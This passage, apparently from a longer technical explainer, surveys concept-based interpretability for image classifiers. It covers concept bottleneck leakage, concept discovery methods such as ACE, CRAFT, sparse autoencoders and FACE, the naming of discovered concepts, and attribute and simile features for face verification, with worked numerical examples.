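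Newer methods take the concepts from the network and name them afterwards. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts them from the activations and uses a multimodal language model to describe them. To keep the list of concepts shorter, *AnyBottle* (2026) repeatedly adds the concept that best accounts for cases where the bottleneck's predictions still differ from a black-box classifier's.

### Which model the explanation describes

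| Design | Kept from the original network | Replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | at most its starting weights | the network, by one trained on concepts |
| Post-hoc | the frozen layers | the final classifier |
| Post-hoc hybrid | the frozen layers | the final classifier, by one for concepts plus a direct path |
| Label-free | the frozen layers | the final classifier |

Despite its name, a post-hoc bottleneck is a new model. Its concept weights explain its own decisions, and they explain the original network's decisions only to the extent that the two models compute the same thing. On CIFAR-100, the original network was right on 70.1% of the pictures and the bottleneck with labelled concepts on 52.0%, so they must have given different answers on at least 18% of them. Even if the two models gave the same answers, they could do so for different reasons. Building a bottleneck therefore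 can't show why a face recognition system already in use declared a match, but if the bottleneck replaces that system, its concept weights explain the matches it declares from then on.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that a model's accuracy is weak evidence that its scores measure the concepts they are named after, because even random projections can give accurate models.

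### Leakage

Leakage is information that the concept scores carry beyond what the concepts mean. It arises because most bottleneck models use soft scores, such as 0.83, rather than yes or no.

A model that scores handwritten digits on one concept, "is a 4", might give a 9 a score of 0.10, because some 9s look like 4s, and a 6 a score of 0.02. Both scores mean "not a 4", but an output predictor trained to tell odd digits from even ones can learn to answer "odd" whenever the score is above 0.05.

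Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that this happens in practice. They removed every 4 and every 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a bottleneck model to classify the rest as odd or even through the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct value of both concepts was "no" for every remaining picture, so a model relying on their meaning should have been 50% accurate. The trained model reached 69%. Training was sequential, so *g* learned its concept scores before the odd and even labels were used. A soft score reflects how far a picture lies from the concept's boundary, which depends on what else is in the picture.

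Leakage helps a model more when its list of concepts is incomplete. In another of their experiments, three independent properties were each present half the time, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were present. Any two of the properties determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time, and otherwise leave "yes" and "no" equally likely. Predicting from two properties alone therefore gives an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with only those two concepts reached 0.999, so its two scores must also have carried information about the third property.

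*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

leakage = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*),

where *c* stands for the yes-or-no concept values, *ĉ* for the soft scores, and *H* for the remaining uncertainty about the answer *y* in bits. With two of the three properties known, half the cases are certain and the other half are worth one bit each, so *H*(*y* | *c*) is 0.5. If the soft scores settled every case, the leakage would be 0.5 bits. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) also identifies leakage between concepts, where the score for one carries information about another. It adds that models with a small λ are more prone to leak.

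Park tested how much a model can achieve through leakage alone by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels had nothing to do with the pictures. A bottleneck that passes only yes-or-no values fell to 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, the level of guessing. A label-free bottleneck still reached 65.3%, about the same as with the right labels. This shows that the final classifier in a label-free model hardly needs the concepts to be meaningful. It doesn't show that label-free concepts are normally meaningless, because Park had to switch off the filter for poorly reproduced concepts, which would have removed every concept in this test.

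Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, gave classifiers the concepts that a human annotator had marked in each bird photograph. The best classifier identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while published bottleneck models exceed 70%. Labels from a single annotator per photograph are noisy, so 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit. But when the researchers restricted the concept predictor to small patches of the image, the accuracy obtainable from its scores fell from 72% to 43%. Much of the accuracy gap had therefore come from scores that drew on the whole bird.

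### "There was never a bottleneck"

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the design. Training requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept, but the loss doesn't prevent the score from containing other information too. In the worst case, a single score could encode the whole picture and still satisfy the concept loss perfectly.

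They tested this on Shapes3D, a set of synthetic scenes, with the task of naming an object's shape. They left some properties off the concept list and measured how much the model's concept layer revealed about them beyond what the listed concepts did. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, this extra information removed 18.1% of the uncertainty about the colours of the floor and wall, and 20.6% of the uncertainty about the orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. A user who corrects a concept by overwriting its score also overwrites any other information the score carries. On datasets with informative concepts, correcting several concepts in an ordinary model could even increase its error.

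Their remedy, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, adds a penalty that pulls each score towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If every picture with a bone spur gets about the same score, the small differences that remain can't carry much other information. With the strongest penalty, measured leakage in Shapes3D fell to zero, and accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%. Almudévar and colleagues don't consider the lower accuracy a defect, because the concepts never contained enough information to identify the shape. With the weakest penalty, measured leakage was only 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%. Enough information to identify the shape was evidently still getting through, so a low leakage figure doesn't guarantee that the model relies only on the named concepts.

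In a later comparison, *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) measured the remedy's concept accuracy on birds at 72%, whereas Almudévar and colleagues had reported about 96%. On PartImageNet, which has 40 concepts for 158 classes, the remedy's task accuracy was 72%. A classifier given the true concept values reached only about 12%, so most of the model's accuracy there must have come from something other than those values.

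The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before *f* receives it. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in models that do this, but the models were 9–10% accurate on PartImageNet. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* holds that such models can't leak by definition. Saralajew and colleagues object that rounding alone doesn't remove information about the class. When labels are assigned by species, each bird species has its own list of yes-or-no values. A model can recognise the species from any cue and output its list, which *f* then matches back to the species. This doesn't count as leakage under the formal definition, because the scores contain nothing beyond the labels, but "curved beak" in the explanation then gives no information about the beak in the picture.

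*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes another remedy, which adds a separate channel for information the concepts miss and models the dependencies between yes-or-no concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits the information that flows from the input to the concepts, and reports less leakage without a loss of accuracy. However, low leakage scores can be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one architecture scored close to zero because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

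### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to remove leakage altogether, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model confined to an incomplete list will be too inaccurate to use. The paper calls leakage benign if it supplies information the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the representation that an intervention overwrites. To encourage benign leakage, training adds a loss term for the error in the model's answer when every concept is set to its true value.

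In a bird identification test with only 22 concepts, a hybrid with 500 additional unnamed activations reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck. The hybrid also did better when concepts were corrected. The two models used the named concepts similarly. Espinosa Zarlenga compared their five largest weights for each species, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two training runs of the independent bottleneck shared 4.5, and a hybrid trained without the extra term shared only 2.0.

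This is good evidence that a leaking model can respond sensibly to corrections, but weaker evidence that its named concepts explain its decisions. The hybrid was right on at least a quarter of the photographs that the independent bottleneck got wrong, and those answers probably depend largely on the 500 unnamed activations. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial but argues that they are still useful. They may well be useful to a radiologist who wants to correct the model's reading of a bone spur, but for a person who wants to know why the model chose one species over another, the list of concepts may leave out the deciding feature.

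## How are concepts discovered in a network's activations, and who names them?

Discovery methods extract recurring patterns from a network's activations without starting from a list of concepts. A person or another model then names the patterns. The analyst no longer has to guess what the network uses, but has to work out what each pattern means.

### One problem with different constraints

Most discovery methods solve a version of the same problem. The analyst feeds many pieces of pictures to the network and arranges the activations in a table *A*, with one row per piece and one column per activation. The method then looks for two simpler tables whose product comes close to *A*:

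*A* ≈ *UW*ᵀ.

Each column of *W* is a concept vector. Each row of *U* holds one piece's concept scores, which measure how much of each concept the piece contains. The usual measure of how close *UW*ᵀ is to *A* is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

Suppose a layer has three activations, and three crops from zebra pictures produce these rows:

- coat: (2, 0, 1)
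- grass: (0, 2, 2)
- coat and grass: (2, 1, 2)

The task is to rebuild all three rows from two concepts without using negative numbers. The coat row has a zero in second place, and since nothing can cancel, it can only be built from concept vectors that also have a zero there. Likewise, the grass row can only be built from vectors with a zero in first place. The two concept vectors must therefore be multiples of these two rows, and the simplest choice is the rows themselves. The third row is then 1×(2, 0, 1) + 0.5×(0, 2, 2), so its concept scores are 1 and 0.5. The reconstruction error is zero, and people can follow how the parts add up.

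Different constraints produce different concepts. K-means, a common clustering method, assigns each row to exactly one cluster and replaces it with the cluster's average, so each row of *U* contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. With two clusters, K-means groups the mixed crop with the coat and gives it a grass score of zero. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows negative numbers, so it could represent the coat as "coat and grass" minus half of "grass", which is exact but hard to interpret as a description of a coat.

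In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) compared clustering, PCA and non-negative factorisation on ResNet-50. They rebuilt the activations using between 5 and 50 concepts per class and passed them through the rest of the network. PCA preserved the network's predictions best, non-negative factorisation came close, and clustering did worst. But the non-negative concepts were the most interpretable in their tests with people, so their method, ICE, uses non-negative factorisation.

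How much information clustering loses depends on the task. Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, built a surrogate model that predicts a picture's class using only the clusters its activations belong to. The surrogate agreed with the original network on 92.3% of test pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but on only 61% in a test with 20 broader classes from CIFAR-100.

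### ACE: clustering segments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the clustering approach, ACE, which explains one class at a time.

1. They take 50 pictures of a class, such as police vans, and cut each picture into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The three sizes are meant to capture objects, parts and textures. Together they give 7,250 segments.
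2. They enlarge each segment to the network's input size and fill the space around it with grey.
3. They run the segments through Inception-V3, an image classifier, and record the activations in a late layer.
4. K-means sorts the segments into 25 clusters. The researchers keep the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre, and drop clusters that have few members or come from only a few pictures.
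5. Each remaining cluster serves as a set of examples for TCAV, which scores its importance to the class.

For police vans, the "Police" lettering was important, but the asphalt was not. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked. Someone listing concepts for "basketball" could easily have left jerseys out.

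Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the concepts were sufficient for classification by scattering examples of a class's four most important concepts over a blank image. In 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. For such classes, the arrangement of the parts apparently has little effect on the network's classification.

ACE keeps at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments, and Zhang and colleagues object that it doesn't measure how much information is lost by discarding the rest. The grey filling is another weakness, because the network may respond to it.

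### CRAFT: adding up parts

*CRAFT* replaces segments with rectangular crops and clusters with non-negative factorisation.

1. The analyst collects pictures that the network assigns to a class, whether or not it is right. Using only correct answers would hide the patterns behind its mistakes.
2. The analyst cuts crops from the pictures and enlarges them to the input size. Many networks see crops during training, so these need no grey filling.
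3. The network processes the crops, and the factorisation turns their activations into concept vectors *W* and scores *U*.
4. For a new picture with activations *a*, the analyst keeps *W* fixed and looks for the non-negative scores *u* that bring *uW*ᵀ closest to *a*. With the two vectors from the zebra crops, the activations (4, 1, 3) give scores of 2 for coat and 0.5 for grass.
5. A sensitivity index ranks the concepts by their effect on the class score.
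6. A heatmap for each concept shows where in the picture its score comes from.

If a concept is hard to understand, the analyst can take the top-scoring 10% of crops for that concept and factorise their activations in an earlier layer. Late layers tend to merge the features of a class, which an earlier layer may still keep separate. In a test of this step, people chose which of two groups a crop fitted better, and they picked the narrower group about three times in four.

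In one example, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a man on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

*CRAFT* also tested whether such explanations help people predict a classifier's answers, and found that they helped with one classifier but not with another. For a classifier that separated huskies from wolves, people who had studied the explanations were right 95.5% of the time in the last session, compared with 62.9% for people without them. For a classifier that separated two kinds of fox, people who had studied the explanations were right 49.4% of the time, compared with 58.8% without them.

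### Concepts with more than one direction

A single vector may not capture a concept that varies in several ways, so *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) represents each concept as a subspace, such as a plane. It sorts the activations into clusters that each lie near a different subspace, then finds vectors that span each subspace. A final subspace contains whatever the concept subspaces leave out.

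The zebra network from the first section shows how this divides up a logit. Its activations were (3, 1, 2), and its weights for "zebra" were (2, 0, 1) with a constant of −1. Suppose that one concept, "coat", covers the plane of the first two activations, and that no concept covers the third. Then the coat contributes 2×3 + 0×1 = 6, the remainder contributes 1×2 = 2, and adding the constant of −1 gives a logit of 7. The remainder includes whatever the concepts don't cover, so the total is always correct and isn't evidence that the concepts are right. But the size of the remainder shows how much they leave out.

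MCD treats each position in a layer's activation map as a separate piece, which produces blocky regions. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, keep the subspaces but obtain the pieces from Segment Anything, a model trained on outlines that people had checked or drawn. Their method, HU-MCD, also masks the picture inside the network, so it needs no filling colour. People matched a highlighted region to the right concept 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, whose concepts for the same class often looked alike. But HU-MCD's segments may hide patterns the network uses that don't follow the outlines of objects.

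### Sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far typically look for a few dozen concepts at most. A sparse autoencoder learns a far larger dictionary, with more concept vectors than the layer has activations. It can do this because only a few of the vectors are allowed to be active on any one input.

The method is a small network with two steps. An encoder computes a score for each feature *i*, and a decoder adds up the features' vectors *d*ᵢ in proportion to the scores:

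*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · (*a* − *b*) + *c*ᵢ)

*â* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ.

Training adjusts the vectors *e*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ and the constants *b* and *c*ᵢ so that *â* is close to *a* and few scores are non-zero. The scores correspond to *U* and the vectors *d*ᵢ to *W*.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the dictionary has three vectors: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) could be 3 of the first vector plus 4 of the second, or 5 of the third. Both are exact, but sparsity favours the latter because it uses one vector instead of two. This approach assumes that networks store more concepts than they have activations, by having concepts share activations, and that only a few concepts occur at once.

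Sparsity doesn't guarantee that each feature has one meaning. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of sparse autoencoders for language models, with dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features. The ten features that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and for more than 30% in some autoencoders. The features that contributed most were less interpretable than the others and more often near-duplicates. An average over all features can therefore overstate how interpretable and distinct these features are.

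### How much does a discovered concept matter?

A factorisation finds patterns in the activations, but the network may make little use of them. ACE ranks its clusters by TCAV scores, which don't measure the size of a concept's influence.

*CRAFT* uses total Sobol indices, a tool from sensitivity analysis. The analyst multiplies each concept's score by a random number *M* between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records how the class score *Y* changes. The index of concept *i* is

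*S*ᵢ = (average variance of *Y* when only *M*ᵢ changes) / (variance of *Y* when all the *M* change).

In the zebra network, stripes contributed 6 points and legs 2, so *Y* = 6*M*₁ + 2*M*₂ − 1. The variance of a term grows with the square of its coefficient, so the Sobol indices are 36/40 = 0.9 for stripes and 4/40 = 0.1 for legs. Their shares of the points are 0.75 and 0.25, so Sobol indices exaggerate the gap between strong and weak concepts. They also don't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score, and one that lowered the zebra score by 6 points would get the same 0.9. Even so, Sobol indices ranked concepts better than TCAV in *CRAFT*'s tests, where removing the concepts they ranked highest changed the output faster than removing those TCAV ranked highest.

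Neither method shows whether the concepts are sufficient together. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this with a completeness score:

η = (accuracy from the concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing).

To measure how accurately the concept scores predict the class, a small network is trained to map them back to activations, which the original network's remaining layers then classify. If guessing is 50% accurate, the original network 90% and the concept scores 80%, then η, the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that the concept scores recover, is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.75.

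This score has two weaknesses. Accuracy here means agreement with the correct labels, so the score doesn't directly measure whether the concepts reproduce the network's mistakes. The small network, which has 500 hidden units, can also exploit leakage, which raises completeness just as it raises a bottleneck model's accuracy.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that, for a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no classifier, the accuracy term can be calculated without training the extra network. The calculation uses only how often the classifier gives each answer with and without the concept. For example, suppose half the pictures contain stripes, and the classifier labels 90% of those and 5% of the others "zebra". The best way of guessing the classifier's label from stripes alone is then right for (90% + 95%)/2 = 92.5% of pictures.

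Yeh and colleagues then divide the completeness among the concepts with Shapley values, which come from game theory, and call the result ConceptSHAP. A concept's value is the completeness it adds, averaged over every order of adding the concepts. Suppose that "striped" alone has a completeness of 0.6, "four-legged" alone 0.4 and both together 0.8. "Striped" adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. "Four-legged" adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its value is 0.3. The values sum to 0.8, the completeness of the pair. Computing them takes longer with more concepts, because the number of possible sets doubles with each extra concept.

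### Patterns that the classifier ignores

Importance scores can only rank the concepts the factorisation has found, and a small reconstruction error doesn't ensure that it has found the ones that matter. For example, a layer might have two activations, one for grass and one for stripes, while the method can use only one concept. A grass crop gives (3, 0) and a striped crop gives (0, 1). The classifier ignores grass: its logit for "zebra" is 6s − 3, where s is the stripe activation, and its logit for "not a zebra" is fixed at 0.

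A concept vector for grass rebuilds the first crop perfectly but turns the second into (0, 0), with a squared error of 1. A vector for stripes loses the grass instead, with a squared error of 9. Grass is the better concept by reconstruction error, but when the classifier receives the striped crop as rebuilt from grass, its probability of "zebra" drops from 0.95 to 0.05.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference, add a penalty for such changes. Their method minimises

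½ |*A* − *UW*ᵀ|² + λ · KL(*p* ‖ *q*),

where *p* is the classifier's list of class probabilities for the original activations and *q* the list for the rebuilt ones. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the sum over the classes of *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*q*ₖ). It is zero if the two lists are the same. In the example, the divergence is about 2.7 with the grass vector and 0 with the stripes vector. If λ is 2, grass costs 0.5 + 2×2.7 = 5.9 and stripes cost 4.5, so stripes become the better concept.

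By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities add up to at most √(2·KL), where KL is the divergence. This bounds only the change in the classifier's output. Different sets of concepts can preserve the same output, so a small divergence doesn't identify a unique set.

Before FACE, Yeh and colleagues had used the classifier to discover concepts. They learned concept vectors by maximising the probability of the correct class, with added terms that keep each concept close to a group of similar patches and different from the other concepts. FACE applies this idea to non-negative factorisation and uses the network's own prediction instead of the correct label, which is better suited to explaining the network.

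For pictures that ResNet-34 classified as rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept, while FACE ranked the fur of the body first. Bhusal and colleagues argue that the head may be more intuitive to people, but that the network does not necessarily rely on what people find intuitive. They did not score the rabbit class, so the only support for fur is FACE's better results on the classes they did score.

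Those results cover ten classes from ImageNet, five from COCO (everyday scenes) and four from CelebA (celebrity portraits). The table gives the figures for ResNet-34. Deletion is the average loss of accuracy as the researchers remove concepts, starting with the most important. Insertion is the average accuracy as they add concepts in the same order. Better results have higher deletion and insertion scores and a lower divergence.

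| Data | Method | Divergence | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.908 |
| | CRAFT | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.932 |
| | FACE | 0.220 | 0.891 | 0.969 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.596 | 0.632 | 0.883 |
| | CRAFT | 0.600 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| | FACE | 0.458 | 0.894 | 0.971 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.212 | 0.365 | 0.910 |
| | CRAFT | 0.110 | 0.604 | 0.953 |
| | FACE | 0.021 | 0.635 | 0.971 |

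ICE had the smallest reconstruction error on all three collections, which supports the argument that reconstruction is a poor guide to the classifier's behaviour. In the most striking case, the network classified all of COCO's original pictures of trains correctly and still recognised all of them from FACE's rebuilt activations, but it recognised only 40% from CRAFT's.

It is less clear that FACE's advantage comes from the new penalty. When Bhusal and colleagues varied λ on ImageNet, the divergence was 0.302 for every value from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, and higher for every larger value they tried. A λ of 10⁻²⁵ practically switches the penalty off. The starting point of the optimisation had a large effect. For the class "golf", the divergence was 1.49 from a random start and 0.09 from one calculated from *A*. Some of FACE's advantage may therefore come from its starting point. However, replacing the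 penalty with one on differences in the logits raised the divergence from 0.220 to 0.315, so the choice of penalty seems to matter in at least some settings.

High deletion and insertion scores also don't show that the concepts are easy to understand. If a method put everything the classifier needs into one of its 25 concepts, removing that concept would immediately ruin the accuracy, and adding it would immediately restore it. The scores would be about 0.96 and 0.98, but the explanation would be no more informative than "it looks like a zebra". Bhusal and colleagues did not test their concepts with people, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

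### From pattern to name

A discovered concept starts out as a column of numbers. The most common way to name it is to look at the pieces with the highest scores and ask what they have in common. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe ACE's concepts in one word, on average 56% chose the most frequent word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Explaining a decision with "person" would be a different claim about the network than explaining it with "face", even though the numbers are the same.

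In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) let people form the groups themselves. For each of 12 bird species, they trained a small network to reproduce a bird classifier's score from five features. Five annotators then saw heatmaps of the features that mattered most in each picture. They could sort the heatmaps into groups, name the groups and leave out any heatmap that made no sense to them.

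For most species, the annotators left roughly 20–40% of the heatmaps unnamed, and they largely agreed on which ones. When the researchers matched the groups of each pair of annotators one to one, on average 78% of the heatmaps that both had named fell into matching groups. The annotators agreed less on the names themselves, and one person's "Eye" partly matched another's "Head and wing". A feature usually had more than one meaning. Only about half of its named heatmaps belonged to its most common group, so naming each feature once, from a few examples, would have hidden this variety.

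Software can also choose the name. A vision-language model such as CLIP can score how well each phrase on a list fits each crop. The software then picks the phrase whose scores most closely follow the concept's scores. In the zebra example, the coat concept scores 1, 0 and 1 on the three crops. If "striped" scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 and "grassy" scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0.7, the name will be "striped". But "zebra" might score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, and these crops can't show whether the network responds to stripes or to zebras. The method can only pick phrases on the list.

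For sparse autoencoders, a language model usually writes each feature's name after reading inputs that strongly activate the feature. To check the name, another model uses it to predict how the feature will behave on new inputs. Zhang and Wang describe how this check can fail. Suppose a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but only on one word in 10,000. A random sample of text will probably mention neither, so the check can't reveal that a name covering only Socrates is incomplete.

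That is one of two typical naming errors, giving a single name to a mixed pattern. The other is naming a pattern after something that merely accompanies it. The "ski pants" in the moon photograph may be an example, because the man was wearing a spacesuit. Perhaps the pattern responds to any bulky trousers, and people called it "ski pants" because the training pictures of shovels showed ski pants.

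Both errors could affect the match between photographs A and B. Suppose the crops with the highest scores on a discovered concept all show thick eyebrows, many of them above dark glasses. An analyst who names the concept "thick eyebrows" will credit the eyebrows with whatever the glasses contribute. If nearly all the top crops show both features, looking at more of them won't reveal whether the concept depends on the eyebrows, the glasses or both. Crops that show only one of the features, including any with middling scores, would help distinguish these cases.

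### Would another run find the same concepts?

The factorisation of the three zebra crops had only one solution, apart from the order and scale of the concepts, because one crop showed only coat and another only grass. Without the grass crop, infinitely many solutions would fit perfectly. One concept would still be "coat", but the other could be "grass", "coat on grass" or any mixture of the two. The starting point of the optimisation would determine which solution the analyst sees.

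*CRAFT* acknowledges that its solutions may not be unique, but reports that its deletion and insertion results varied little between runs. This is weak evidence that the runs found the same concepts, since all the solutions in the example would reproduce the activations equally well.

Bhusal and colleagues compared the concept vectors from different subsets of the data for the class "golf". On their measure of stability, the vectors scored 0.64 with a random starting point and 0.84 with the calculated one. A fixed starting point makes runs agree more often, but other solutions may still fit.

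The concepts found can also depend on how many the analyst asks for. Zhang and colleagues point out that PCA keeps its existing vectors when the analyst asks for one more, whereas non-negative factorisation finds a new set. A concept named "coat" in a list of 20 may therefore have no counterpart in a list of 25. Before relying on a name, an analyst should repeat the discovery with other pictures, starting points and numbers of concepts, and check that a similar vector appears each time.

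## Should the concepts be designed by people or learned from data?

Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, tried both designed and learned variables on the same task. They designed 65 attributes, such as "eyeglasses" and "curly hair". The learned variables, called similes, described how parts of a face resembled those of 60 reference people. For example, a face might have a mouth like Barack Obama's and a nose like Owen Wilson's.

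### Attributes and similes

The system decides in four steps whether two photographs show the same person.

1. Software finds the face and several landmarks on it, then warps the picture to bring the landmarks into standard positions.
2. It measures colours, edge strengths and the directions in which brightness changes, in regions such as the eyes or the mouth. It keeps the values as they are, or reduces them to a histogram or to a mean and variance.
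3. A separate classifier for each attribute or simile turns a selection of these measurements into a score from −1 to 1.
4. A final classifier compares the scores of the two photographs.

If a trait scores *a* in one photograph and *b* in the other, the final classifier receives |*a* − *b*| and *ab*, each multiplied by a weight that is largest when the average of *a* and *b* is near zero. Suppose photographs A and B from the first section score 0.8 and 0.7 for thick eyebrows, and 0.9 and −0.8 for glasses. Before weighting, the eyebrows give a difference of 0.1 and a product of 0.56. The glasses give a difference of 1.7 and a product of −0.72, which is negative because only one photograph shows glasses. The final classifier combines these numbers non-linearly, so people can't read the rule it uses even though the attributes have names.

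Each attribute required at least 500 labelled faces that had it and 500 that didn't. Kumar and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept a label only if three workers agreed on it. They turned 6.5 million individual judgements into more than 125,000 labels in a month, for less than $5,000.

The similes needed no such labels. A classifier learns "eyes like reference person 1" by separating that person's eyes, in up to 600 photographs, from other people's eyes. The researchers only had to know who was in each photograph, and they had found the photographs by searching the web for people's names. Combining 60 people, eight regions of the face and six types of measurement gives 2,880 possible similes.

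They tested both kinds on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection, using 6,000 pairs of photographs.

| Traits | Accuracy | Reduction in errors from the previous best method |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 83.62% | 23.92% |
| Similes | 84.14% | 26.34% |
| Both | 85.29% | 31.68% |

From these figures, the previous best method appears to have got about 21.5% of the pairs wrong, compared with 14.7% for the combination. The half-point gap between attributes and similes is too small to rank them, because accuracy varied by more than a point between the ten parts of the test.

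Kumar and colleagues introduced similes because they expected many cues to a person's identity to be impossible to describe, at least concisely. Adding similes to the attributes removed about a tenth of the errors made with attributes alone, so the similes did add information, but that information could still be describable in words. The 65 attributes don't include eye colour, for instance, which a simile based on the colours of the eye region could pick up. The similes may also have measured some of the listed features more accurately.

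Deep face templates have since become more accurate than both kinds of trait, as the error rates in the first section suggest. A template is also further from ordinary language than a simile, because training determines all of its numbers and none of them is tied even to a reference person.

### Cost, coverage, error and legibility

The measurements in the second step are variables too. A person writes a formula for a colour histogram, a distance between landmarks or a ratio of two distances, and the computer applies it to every picture. With the clusters of activations from the last section, this makes four kinds of variable.

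| Variable | Labelling cost | Coverage | Measurement error | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-engineered measurement | None | What a formula can capture | Varies with pose and lighting | Clear definition, but often no everyday meaning |
| Labelled attribute | At least 1,000 labels each for Kumar and colleagues | What people can name and think of listing | Anyone can check it against the picture | Usually high |
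| Likeness to a reference example | Only the identity of the reference | Can include cues without words | No agreed right answer for a new face | Depends on knowing the reference |
| Cluster of activations | None beforehand, but people may have to name it | Recurring patterns in the network | Undefined until somebody names it | Ranges from obvious to meaningless |

An exact formula can still give a poor measurement. Suppose a person's eyes are 60 mm apart and the nose is 50 mm long, a ratio of 1.2. If the head turns 30 degrees to the side, the visible distance between the eyes shrinks to about 52 mm and the ratio falls to 1.04, although the face is the same. AlignFace, described in a later section, also explains matches with measured features.

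Kumar and colleagues trained their attribute classifiers to tolerate such changes, but the classifiers still made mistakes. In 2009, their accuracy was 93.4% for eyebrow thickness, 91.6% for eyeglasses and only 68.9% for curly hair. If these errors were independent, all six feature values in the table for photographs A and B would be right 35% of the time. A later section covers how such errors affect an explanation.

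A reader can spot a wrong attribute by looking at the photograph, but it is much harder to judge whether a stranger's nose resembles Owen Wilson's. An unnamed cluster can't be wrong in this sense, but only because it has no meaning to check.

### How much do named concepts leave out?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, studied coverage on CelebA, the collection of celebrity portraits. They trained a network to estimate 40 facial attributes, then explained its score for one of them using its scores for the other 39:

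*ŷ* ≈ α₁(*x*)*y*₁ + α₂(*x*)*y*₂ + … + α₃₉(*x*)*y*₃₉ + *b*.

Here *ŷ* is the score to be explained, *y*ᵢ is the score for another attribute, and αᵢ(*x*) is that attribute's weight for photograph *x*. The product αᵢ(*x*)*y*ᵢ is the attribute's contribution to *ŷ*. In one photograph, the network's negative score for "goatee" contributed positively to the score for "attractive".

| Attribute explained | Network's accuracy | Accuracy using the other 39 | Relative deviation |
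|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 81.5% | 74.9% | 0.096 |
| Heavy makeup | 92.3% | 88.9% | 0.064 |
| Male | 98.7% | 97.7% | 0.052 |
| Young | 88.3% | 82.0% | 0.088 |
| Average | 90.2% | 85.9% | 0.075 |

The relative deviation is the average gap between the network's score and the explanation's, divided by the range of the network's scores. By this measure, the attributes recovered "male" best and "attractive" worst. Explanations that used more attributes left less unexplained.

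Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits of the vocabulary, but their method can hide those limits because a second network, with 152 layers, computes new weights for every photograph. Suppose *b* is 1 and an attribute scores 2 in two photographs, for which the original network's outputs are 5 and −3. Weights of 2 and −2 on that attribute reproduce both outputs exactly, even if the attribute is unrelated to them. The researchers knew that the second network could rely on a few concepts as a shortcut, and they discouraged this early in training. Even so, the 39 attributes would probably have explained less with fixed weights.

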